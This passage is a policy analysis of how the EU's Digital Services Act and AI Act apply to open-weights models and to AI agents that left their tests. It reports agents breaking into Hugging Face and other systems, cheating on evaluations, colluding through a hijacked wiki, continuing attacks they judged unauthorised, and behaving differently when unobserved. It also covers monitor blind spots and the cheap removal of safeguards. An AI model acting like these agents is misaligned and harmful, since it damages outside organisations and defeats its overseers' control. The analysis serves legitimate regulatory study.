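The rule works badly for removing safeguards, which takes little computation. Training K3.1 Pro on ten million tokens of text to stop it from refusing requests would take about 6 × 10^18 operations, roughly one 500,000th of the limit. The one-third limit is only an indication, so the AI Office could argue that a small change with a large effect on risk should count. Otherwise the person who made the change would have no duties as a model provider, although criminal law might apply to what they or their users did next.

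Moonshot remains responsible for the original model. Since the removal of safeguards is foreseeable, a serious assessment should include tests of the model without them and cover what happens if someone trains it further for attacks. Moonshot's comparison with an unfiltered version is a useful start, but it measured the effect of leaving material out, not how easily someone could put it back.

### A developer in Beijing

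The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and the guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. A developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative there in writing. The representative keeps the documentation for the authorities and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office.

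The AI Office can fine a Chinese developer on the same terms as a European one, but it may struggle to collect the fine if the company has no assets in the EU. The Office has more influence over a developer that wants European customers for its app and API. Even if Moonshot lost those customers, people could still run the weights it has published.

Chinese law may matter more than EU law here. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding security flaws, according to The Indian Express. The rules were still a draft, and it is unclear whether they would cover the weights of a general-purpose model. If they did, they would give Moonshot a stronger reason to hold back its next model than the prospect of an EU fine.

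### The four questions for Kimi K3.1 Pro

1. **Is there a designated service?** No. Hugging Face has only the lighter duties of a hosting service and online platform, and a copy on someone's own servers may involve no service at all. If a designated search engine or social network built Kimi into its product, the DSA would cover that use.

2. **Is the harm in an Article 34 category?** Yes in principle, because a serious cyber attack threatens public security, but Article 34 does not apply without a designated service. For the duties that do apply, the file would have to be illegal content, and a lawful general-purpose model usually is not.

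3. **Does the risk stem from that service's design, functioning or use in the EU?** There is no designated service from which it could stem. If the Commission designated Hugging Face, the site's role in distributing the model would arguably be enough on a wide reading. Hugging Face could reply that the attack happened on other computers and that similar models were available elsewhere.

4. **Can an Article 35 measure change the model, or only what surrounds it?** Neither at present. A designated Hugging Face could remove the file or limit who may download it, but only Moonshot could change the official model, and existing copies would stay as they are. The AI Act can require Moonshot to assess and reduce the risk before publication, which is the last point at which anyone can control the model.

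## AI agents that left their test environments: risk before any service exists

Moonshot lost control of its model by publishing it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were still testing had broken into the computers of other organisations, which nobody had asked them to attack. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with access to software tools.

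### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests from July 2026 that measured how well several models could attack software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got around its controls and broke into parts of the company's research network and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

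In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages through a shared internal system. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. But the people who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed. From about 10 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials to its messaging platform. Hugging Face reported the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI received its first security alert on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

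The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Many agents already had the correct answer but reasoned that the scoring would also check how they had found it. The scoring did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to join in. Others noted that they probably had no authorisation to attack Hugging Face but continued anyway.

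OpenAI blamed misalignment and missing safeguards, and called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose that period, although agents were still attacking its own network on 19 July.

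A second OpenAI incident took place in Europe. Researchers found that the company's agents had occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts on it, mostly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it misalignment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### Anthropic's change of mind

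OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that had built the tests.

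- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. It made the same mistake in four runs and never stopped, even after recognising that the system was real.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
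- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

At first Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had received false information about where they were. It later withdrew much of that defence. In a longer assessment, Anthropic describes "biased reasoning", which is interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often, but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

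The assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic still says that its models never pursued a goal beyond the assigned task, worked together or hid what they had done. OpenAI's agents did work together, which makes the Hugging Face case the more worrying of the two.

### What the Commission has asked

In August, the AI Office sent general questions to more than 30 companies. On 9 October, the European Commission held a special meeting of the AI Act's scientific panel about models that had escaped control. The same day, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests for information, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

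The Commission asked more specific questions on 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, as Diário de Notícias reports in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

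On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no formal step. The Commission's spokesperson had said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

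All of this is happening under the AI Act. There is no public sign that the Commission has raised the incidents under the DSA.

### Why the DSA does not apply

Article 34 of the DSA covers the risks of a designated service, and a closed test is not a service. These tests also had no "recipients of the service", the DSA's term for users, since the developers both sent the prompts and received the answers. The main damage was unauthorised access to computers, which can happen without anyone reading or sharing content. ChatGPT was not yet a designated service in July, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products.

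The intermediaries in these incidents were mostly victims. Hugging Face is a hosting service, and the German wiki and the site where Mythos 5 published its package probably are too. If someone reported the private data that OpenAI's agents had copied into a public dataset, Hugging Face would have to handle the notice. The DSA's lighter duties therefore fall on the sites that the agents attacked or used, while the company running the agents has no duty under Article 34.

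### The same model inside ChatGPT

The best counter-argument is that once OpenAI puts a model into ChatGPT, the model's tendencies become part of how a designated service functions. If the model tends to break into other systems when a task is too hard, that tendency is then a risk of ChatGPT's design, even if OpenAI first observed it in the laboratory.

As with weapons, OpenAI can hardly call an effect unforeseeable after publishing a technical report about it. ChatGPT's risk assessment due in January 2027 should therefore examine the tendency, at least for any ChatGPT function that lets a model use websites or run code. There would still be a dispute over whether such a function belongs to the designated search engine.

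OpenAI's follow-up test weakens this argument, though. The company measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software in place. The model keeps its abilities in ChatGPT, but much of its tendency to attempt such attacks depends on the product around it. An honest assessment of ChatGPT could therefore find a small risk and reveal little about what the model does in a test without safeguards.

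A small rate of bad runs can still matter in a popular product. With invented numbers, if the rate fell from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 and people started a million such tasks a day, there would still be ten bad runs a day. The real rate may be far lower, because most users do not ask ChatGPT to break into software.

The argument also fails for several of the models involved. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for ChatGPT, and there is no public sign that the Commission has designated any Anthropic service. Even where the argument holds, the DSA's duty begins only when OpenAI is about to deploy the model. The Hugging Face intrusion happened before then, so the DSA could at most have reduced a later risk from the same tendency.

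### The case that testing is exempt from the AI Act

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) also exempts any research, testing or development activity before a model or system is on the market or in service. According to the recital behind these exemptions, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

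The second exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased model well, because evaluating what a model can do is clearly a form of testing. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident likely falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needs an update to cover models still in testing.

Article 3(63) of the AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from its definition of a "general-purpose AI model". OpenAI can also argue that its internal model fell outside this definition. If so, Article 55 imposed no duties on OpenAI for that model.

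Article 2(6) is a weaker defence. OpenAI runs such tests partly to decide which safeguards its products need, so it would be hard to show that research was the sole purpose.

### The case that the AI Act applies

The duty in Article 55 of the AI Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks extends to a model's "development", and Recital 110 states that these risks can arise along the entire lifecycle of a model. This wording would seem to have very little effect if the law did not apply before a model's release.

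The companies can reasonably answer that a developer that sells a model may have to account for dangers from its development, such as theft of the weights, without the law regulating every test during that development. Developers also keep training models that are already on sale. Both readings give "development" a meaning, and a recital cannot override Article 2.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official has suggested a middle position. The Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as the official thinks happened with Hugging Face. This makes practical sense, because there is much less reason to protect an experiment once it damages someone else's property. But it is hard to find support for this position in the Act's text. Placing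 a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face by breaking into it. An effect on the EU market helps show that a risk is systemic, but whether the Act applies is a separate question.

The last sentence of Article 2(8) may offer firmer ground, since it excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, and the agents did act on real systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and both companies had planned a closed test. The definition fits a different incident slightly better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access,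 though these too were tests of dangerous abilities rather than trials of a product.

The Commission's position is stronger for models that were already on the market, because Article 2(8) no longer protects them. The Commission's question about which models caused the incidents is therefore important. OpenAI calls the main model internal, but not GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic refers to its "production models", but says the incidents occurred in tests it regularly runs before release. The outcome may depend on whether each model was on the EU market on the day of the run.

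The Commission's 2025 guidelines could widen this route. They treat everything a developer builds from the same large training run as part of one model's lifecycle, before and after release. If OpenAI's internal model shares such a run with a product, the Commission could treat it as a version of a model already on the market. OpenAI has not said whether they share a run, only that the two are comparable in scale.

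Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This claim would be most convincing for the models the companies sell, because both companies must assess the risk of losing control of those models, and incidents in their laboratories are relevant evidence. The exemption probably applies to a model used only inside the company.

Timing is another difficulty, because the intrusions took place between January and July 2026 and the Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August. The duties were already in force, but the companies may well argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before that date.

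### Models that companies use but never release

Companies also use unreleased models internally. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), describes an internal Anthropic model that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". In May 2026, METR reviewed agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and that some agents had tried to hide what they had done.

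Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, sees a case for applying the AI Act as soon as a company deploys a system internally, or when people in the EU use its output. Under the Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. On this view, the testing exemption ends when the model starts doing real work, for instance when engineers in a company's EU office start using it to write code.

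This is persuasive for coding assistants and other everyday tools. It is less persuasive in the Hugging Face case, because those agents were taking a test. The law also has a mismatch, since it defines "putting into service" for AI systems but applies the duties in Article 55 to models. The Commission's 2024 guidance helps, because its exception for purely internal models does not cover models with systemic risk, but the guidance does not bind courts.

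The Code of Practice goes further than the Act's wording. Its signatories commit to managing systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle and to running lighter evaluations at set points during development. Their report to the AI Office must also describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. However, they have to submit that report only when they put the model on the market, so a company that keeps its most capable model for its own staff never has to report on it unless lawmakers add duties for internal use.

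### When a company has to report

OpenAI has filed an incident report about the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came "without undue delay". No deadline in the Code clearly fits the wiki incident, because, as The Next Web points out, the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. The five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would suit the Hugging Face intrusion well.

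Any deadline starts only when a company knows about the incident. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses. It is harder to say when OpenAI knew, because one team had seen agents gain internet access in May, but the leaders responsible for security did not understand the problem until July. OpenAI was late in dealing with the problem if a single team's knowledge counts, but counting only the leaders' knowledge would give companies less reason to make sure that warnings reach their leaders.

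### Why misalignment is hard to observe

A regulator can test whether a model can attack a network by giving it one to attack. Testing whether the model would do so without permission is much harder, because its behaviour may depend on whether it treats the situation as real.

Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure might overstate the danger if they would behave better on the real internet. But in the original scenario, Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation when it was not.

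A model that suspects it is being tested can also mislead an examiner in the opposite direction, because it may behave better than it would unobserved. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see the reply. A good test result may therefore partly reflect how well the model recognises tests.

Reading a model's written reasoning, which developers call its chain of thought, helps to some extent. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor with the benefit of hindsight, and Küsters doubts that being able to spot a problem in one record means being able to raise useful alarms across millions. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because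 it too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

The number of records also makes these incidents hard to find. In its second search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found only the same four incidents. The AI Office would need access to the company's records and a great deal of computing power to do the same. The Code requires a model report to give five random examples per test, but these would be very unlikely to include one of these incidents, since Anthropic's July review found six such runs among 141,006.

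Anthropic also concedes that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. An outside examiner would have had to think of testing that combination to find the problem.

Regulators therefore depend heavily on what companies notice and choose to disclose. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission sometimes learns of incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their agents are doing. The AI Office can at least demand records and test models itself. Under the DSA, the Commission could demand only the OpenAI records that concern ChatGPT, and testing the finished product might show only the behaviour that its safeguards allow.

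### The four questions for agents that left their tests

1. **Is there a designated service?** No. The agents ran in closed tests for the developers' own purposes. If OpenAI later uses one of the models in ChatGPT, there is a designated service from then on. Anthropic has none.

2. **Is the harm in an Article 34 category?** Only in part. An intrusion that exposes personal data affects privacy, and one that hit a hospital or power grid would threaten public security. Breaking into a single software company does not clearly do either, and loss of control has no category of its own.

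3. **Does the risk stem from that service's design, functioning or use in the EU?** Not for the 2026 incidents. The same tendency in ChatGPT would stem from its design, although OpenAI's tests suggest that ChatGPT's instructions and software make it much rarer.

4. **Can an Article 35 measure change the model, or only what surrounds it?** Neither, before a model reaches a designated service. Afterwards, the Commission could require stricter limits on what an agent in ChatGPT may do, or possibly retraining. Secure test environments and monitoring during training are matters for the AI Act, if its exemptions leave room for them.

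## Options under the present laws: wider readings, joint assessments and shared evidence

The Commission could narrow some of these gaps without a new law. It could advise designated services to test the models they use, encourage companies to assess model and service together, make better use of the evidence its two enforcement teams can demand, or bring more models under the AI Act's strict duties. Each option depends on how broadly the existing wording can be read, and none can extend the DSA's strictest duties to Character.AI or to a closed laboratory test.

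### Official guidance so far

There is little official guidance on how the two laws fit together. The main passages are Recital 118 of the AI Act and Recital 32 of the 2026 amending regulation, under which the DSA assessment comes first for AI in a designated service. Under Recital 32 in the final text from the Council of the EU, the authorities should also exchange views regularly and take account of fines a company has already received for the same conduct.

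The 2026 regulation requires guidelines by August 2027 for companies that put high-risk AI into products such as medical devices, but it does not require them for search engines and social networks. The Commission could still write guidelines for these services, because Article 96 of the AI Act requires it to explain how the Act relates to other EU law. There is no public sign that it has done so for the DSA.

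### Guidelines on testing models

Article 35(3) of the DSA lets the Commission publish guidelines on mitigating specific risks, in cooperation with national regulators and after a public consultation. In 2024 it published guidelines on elections that directly address generative AI. Under these guidelines, providers whose services could be used to create misleading election content should have testers try to make the AI produce harmful output before release, and should measure its factual accuracy. Providers should also base answers about elections on reliable sources, such as the electoral authorities, warn users of possible errors, and label generated images with a watermark or something similar.

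New guidelines could apply the same approach to the risks in the cases above. For any designated service with a built-in model, the Commission could recommend that the provider:

- test the model as users meet it, with its tools, memory and filters;
- cover help with weapons and cyber attacks as well as misaligned behaviour, or explain why these are irrelevant to the service;
- treat a much more capable replacement model as a reason for a new assessment;
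- obtain the developer's test results if another company made the model.

This would have affected Google, which assessed AI Overviews only briefly, and X, which did not assess Grok at all in its annual reports.

Karathanasis (2025), as summarised in *AI Act and DSA*, supports more detailed guidance, with categories for the severity and probability of risks. The paper also names misalignment and harmful capabilities as risks that the DSA does not fully cover.

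Guidelines are not binding. A provider can choose other measures, although the Commission would expect it to show that they work equally well. Article 35(3) also concerns mitigation, while the duty to assess risks is in Article 34. Guidelines could still cover testing, however, because Article 35 lists the testing of algorithmic systems as a mitigation measure.

Specifying how much risk is acceptable would be harder. Palumbo notes that the election guidelines assume a common understanding of systemic risk without offering a theory of it. The Commission could easily recommend that OpenAI test whether ChatGPT helps novices with a pathogen, but recommending a limit on the risk would take much more work.

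### Reading the DSA more widely

Guidelines cannot extend the DSA to services it does not cover. Bassini and Palumbo, writing in Verfassungsblog, therefore consider a "stick-and-carrot" approach that would apply the DSA to generative AI in general, including standalone chatbots. Chatbot providers would have to let people report illegal content, and the largest would also have to manage systemic risks. In return, providers would get the same protection from liability that hosts have for content they do not know to be illegal.

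They find it paradoxical that Grok inside X is subject to these duties while a comparable standalone chatbot may not be. The proposal would also bring duties closer to the finished product.

A wider reading is difficult to apply to chatbots because the provider generates the answers itself, as Bassini and Palumbo acknowledge. A court might accept a broad reading of "search engine" for ChatGPT but refuse to treat a companion chatbot's output as content from its users. Even if the court accepted both, Articles 34 and 35 would still apply only above 45 million users. The wider reading would therefore add little to the duties Character.AI probably already has as an online platform, and it could make the company harder to sue over what its model writes.

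### One assessment of model and service

Hacker and colleagues propose a "reciprocal risk analysis", in which a company examines how an AI model and a service change each other's risks. Neither law requires this, but both allow it, since the DSA covers a service's related systems and the AI Act covers a model's use.

Suppose OpenAI carries out such an analysis of ChatGPT before a national election.

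Step 1 is to assess how the model changes the risks of the service. An ordinary search engine may rank a misleading page too high, but the user can see which site it comes from and compare it with others. ChatGPT combines several pages into one answer, which may contain a false registration deadline that appears on none of them. OpenAI would make this comparison for every risk in Article 34. Hacker and colleagues stress that AI can change all the existing risk categories, so a provider should assess its effect on each one rather than cover it in a short chapter of its own.

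The second step is to assess how the service changes the model's risks. Suppose the model gives a wrong election deadline in one of every 1,000 laboratory tests. If people ask ChatGPT five million such questions in the last week before the deadline, that error rate would produce 5,000 wrong answers. The service can also reduce the risk, for example by making the model check the electoral authority's website, or increase it by retrieving last year's page. The same step would apply to cyber attacks, since a model that can explain how to break into a network is more dangerous if the product lets it run code.

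**Step 3: what new risks arise from the combination.** A political campaign could publish thousands of web pages written for chatbots rather than people. Hardly anyone would visit them through an ordinary search engine, and a model without web access could not retrieve them. ChatGPT, however, could find the pages and confidently restate their claims. If news sites then quoted ChatGPT, it might find those articles in a later search and treat them as further confirmation. A page could also contain hidden instructions that the model follows while working for the user. Testing the model and the search engine separately could easily miss both problems.

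The results would also affect what the company has to do. In an example from Hacker and colleagues, a developer might respond to bias with more varied training data and output filters. A platform would also have to stop its recommendation software from concentrating biased output on vulnerable groups, even if people then used the platform less.

This is probably the most useful option for a company that controls both the model and the service. X could have used it to see that photo editing, weak safeguards and an account that publishes the results would be much worse together than separately.

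A joint assessment is harder if two companies are involved. Microsoft cannot complete the second step for Bing without knowing how OpenAI's models behave, and OpenAI may regard its test results as confidential. The timetables also differ, because the DSA requires a yearly assessment while the Code of Practice requires a report before a model goes on sale. Part of the joint assessment would have to stay confidential, because the DSA report is eventually made public and detailed results on weapons should not be.

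Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, cited by Hacker and colleagues, describe a "convergence problem" in which different disciplines can model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways and regulators have no principled way to choose between them. A security engineer might count successful attacks, while a political scientist might measure trust in elections. A joint assessment should report such results side by side, because a single risk score would hide the disagreement.

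### What the Commission can demand under each law

The Commission has three sets of investigative powers. The DSA gives it one set, over designated services. The AI Act gives it two more, one over general-purpose models and another over AI systems, including those in designated services. According to Digital Policy Alert, the AI Office's new powers over systems have applied since 2 August 2026.

| | DSA: designated services | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems under the AI Office |
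|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and information | From the provider and from others likely to know about a suspected violation | From the model's developer | From the system's provider, or a user company in the same group |
| Inspection of premises | Yes | No express power | Yes |
| Technical access | Databases and algorithms, with explanations | The model itself, including its source code | The system, with explanations |
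| Independent checks | Yearly audit, plus experts appointed by the Commission | Experts appointed by the Commission to evaluate the model | Experts and auditors appointed by the AI Office |
| Access for outside researchers | Yes, under Article 40 | No | No |

The DSA is better for finding out what happens in real use. The Commission can ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT's filters fail, which complaints users make and what changed after an update. It can also send requests to other businesses, so it could ask OpenAI about a suspected violation in Bing, which Microsoft provides.

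The AI Act is better for finding out what the model can do. The AI Office can test the model through a programming interface, without ChatGPT's filters, and so discover abilities that a test of the finished product would miss. But the Commission must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate a model only to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

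For AI systems, the AI Office can issue either a simple request or a binding decision. A company may refuse a simple request, but it can face a fine if it replies with misleading information. If a company ignores a binding decision, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until it complies.

### Evidence from outside researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives vetted researchers the right to request data, including data for judging whether a provider's measures work. The AI Act has no equivalent. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw clicks away from news sites. They hope for similar research on ChatGPT.

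Researchers without that status, including those at non-profits, can ask for data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. Such data will probably be more useful for X, where Grok posts in public, than for ChatGPT, where most conversations are private.

Neither right gives researchers a copy of the model. They may learn how often ChatGPT cites a certain newspaper, but they cannot retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability returns. Still, a major advantage of their published findings is that both enforcement teams can use them.

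### Using evidence across the two laws

As the Gemini case showed, one team can use evidence the other has obtained only if the company agrees. The AI Act makes part of this rule binding for evidence about AI systems, but for evidence about models it appears only in a recital.

The rule has a good purpose, since a company can defend itself properly only if it knows which violation the authority is investigating. It may also answer more openly if its reply cannot be used in another case. But consent is a weak basis for cooperation, because a company has most reason to refuse when its test results are bad.

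The DSA team can still ask for the AI Office's opinion or send its own request for documents. If it knows that OpenAI has tested a model for election errors, it can demand the results as evidence about ChatGPT.

It is less clear whether the team may send that request because of something it learned from a confidential AI Act file. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents from one investigation as evidence in another, but could open a new inquiry to check what it had learned. If the courts applied this reasoning here, the two teams could alert each other to problems, and each would then gather its own evidence. This would take longer than sharing files, but neither team would have to ignore a danger the other had found.

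Better evidence would not create new duties. If a dangerous ability shows up only in a coding agent outside ChatGPT, the DSA team cannot act on it, however good the test results are.

### A stricter Code of Practice

The AI Office can also encourage revision of the Code of Practice under Article 56 of the AI Act. According to Hacker and colleagues, the drafters disagreed over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal attention to harms such as discrimination. The drafters compromised by recognising risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But the four compulsory risks do not include risks to fundamental rights, which Hacker and colleagues consider a significant gap.

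A revised Code could add large-scale discrimination and harm to users' mental health to that list. It could also set a deadline for reporting near misses with weapons, and require reports on powerful models that companies use only internally.

The 2026 regulation simplified the procedure by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. The Commission must instead publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. Recital 41 confirms that these codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Developers can still rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, but it does not protect them if the AI Office finds a violation.

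This limits how much a revision could achieve. Developers have little reason to accept a much stricter code if signing it gives them no firm legal protection, and some might refuse to sign, as Meta did. The Code also cannot go beyond the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which probably excludes a chatbot's tendency to reinforce users' delusions.

### Designating more models

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold of 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what it must consider:

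- the model's number of parameters;
- the size or quality of its training data;
- the computation used for training;
- the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text or images;
- its performance on tests, its autonomy and its access to tools;
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- its number of registered end users.

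Palumbo points out that the Commission can consider a model's reach as well as its capability when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk. This would help with a model that is nearly as capable as the best ones but took much less computation to train. If 15,000 European companies had access to it, the Commission would have a good case for designation. The developer could ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

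A model's reach alone is probably not enough for the Commission to designate it under the AI Act. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which suggests that a mediocre but very popular model could qualify. But Hacker and colleagues argue that every designated model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it, which requires a link to high-impact capabilities. On their reading, the Commission could hardly designate a simple companion model just because many lonely people talk to it.

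The Commission can update Annex XIII through a delegated act, a measure that Parliament or the member states can block but do not have to negotiate as a new law. It could use one to give more weight to autonomy or access to tools, but not to remove the link to the most advanced models, because that is part of the Act's definition.

### The power to restrict lawful speech

Most of these options would give the Commission more influence over the meaning of vague terms such as "public security" and "civic discourse". Palumbo objects that these are political values with no settled legal meaning, so companies and the Commission exercise "quasi-regulatory" power when they interpret them, making choices that EU law normally reserves for lawmakers and public authorities.

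A platform that removes an illegal post is applying a limit that the law has already set, but if it tackles disinformation by demoting a lawful but misleading post, its main justification may be its own judgement that such posts create a systemic risk. Palumbo finds that large platforms already report restrictions on lawful content as risk mitigation.

Calvet-Bademunt and Barata add that the Commission is a political body and that the same department enforces both laws. They cite a Politico report that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, wanted investigations in 2023 into how X was handling the Israel-Hamas conflict. DSA investigations followed within weeks. They fear that the AI Act's reference to harm to "society as a whole" could likewise be used to suppress particular views.

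AI models could make this worse. When a platform removes a post, it normally has to give the author reasons, and others may notice that it is gone. But if the Commission pressed OpenAI to make ChatGPT's answers about a war more "responsible", users would not know which arguments the model had been trained to leave out.

The objection is much weaker for the gravest intrinsic risks. Testing whether a model breaks into servers without permission restricts nobody's speech. Making it refuse to help with a pathogen limits access to information and could inconvenience students and researchers, but it does not require the Commission to take sides in a political debate. Manipulation and election risks are harder to address because officials may mistake persuasive arguments for harmful ones.

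Guidelines could reduce the danger by limiting what the Commission asks for. The Commission could recommend accuracy on facts that anyone can check, such as polling dates, and state that it will not seek particular answers on disputed political questions. Some scholars whom Palumbo cites read Articles 34 and 35 as giving the Commission no power to demand new restrictions on specific kinds of lawful content. The courts have not confirmed either reading.

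The General Court has rejected Amazon's challenge to its listing as a very large platform. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, distinguishes what the judgment decided about systemic risk from what it left open, so the judgment is not a general approval of the Commission's discretion.

Leaving the terms vague would not remove the discretion either. PPC Land's *systemic risk* notes the criticism that the DSA's open-ended list leaves its meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. Public guidelines issued after consultation are at least easier to challenge than expectations officials express in private meetings.

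### Double work for companies

Karathanasis warns of "over-assessment". Because both laws are vague, companies may carry out exhaustive and expensive evaluations to prove they comply, instead of spending the money on preventing harm. Small and medium-sized companies would suffer most.

That concern is less serious for these options than for EU digital law as a whole, because few small companies run a service with 45 million users or train a model above the computation threshold. A small developer could face the strict duties if the Commission designated its model under Annex XIII, so the Commission should reserve that power for models with unusual abilities or reach.

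Karathanasis recommends a "once only" principle for the largest companies, under which they would not have to report the same information twice. The limits on sharing evidence would not prevent this if the company agreed to the sharing. OpenAI, for example, could submit one joint assessment and let both the DSA and AI Act teams use all of it. It would then not have to write a second report, and the DSA team would get the results of the model tests.

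## Options that need new law: changing either act, or adding liability

Reading the current laws more broadly would not put Character.AI under the DSA's strictest duties, and it would still be unclear whether those laws cover the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lawmakers could cover such cases by amending the DSA or the AI Act, or they could make it easier for injured people to sue.

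### A place for chatbots in the DSA

The DSA's formal review has just begun. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, a call for evidence runs from 4 December 2026 to 22 January 2027. The review will examine which services the DSA covers and how it fits with other laws, and the Commission aims to finish by November 2027. If it proposed an amendment that month, and the amendment took 22 months from proposal to signature as the DSA did, the change would become law around September 2029.

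The simplest amendment would add a category of service to the DSA. CCDH (2026) wants the review to place "online chatbots" beside online platforms and search engines. Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, would base duties on what a service does. Kaun argues that a service that stores what users type, can produce harmful output and reaches millions of people every day should have the same duties as other online services.

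Either version would settle the dispute over ChatGPT, because conversations without a web search would count too. The Commission could also designate Grok.com if it had enough EU users. Competing chatbots would then face the same rules, which matters because the problem extends beyond one company. Kaun cites CCDH tests in which eight of ten popular chatbots would help a teenager plan a violent attack.

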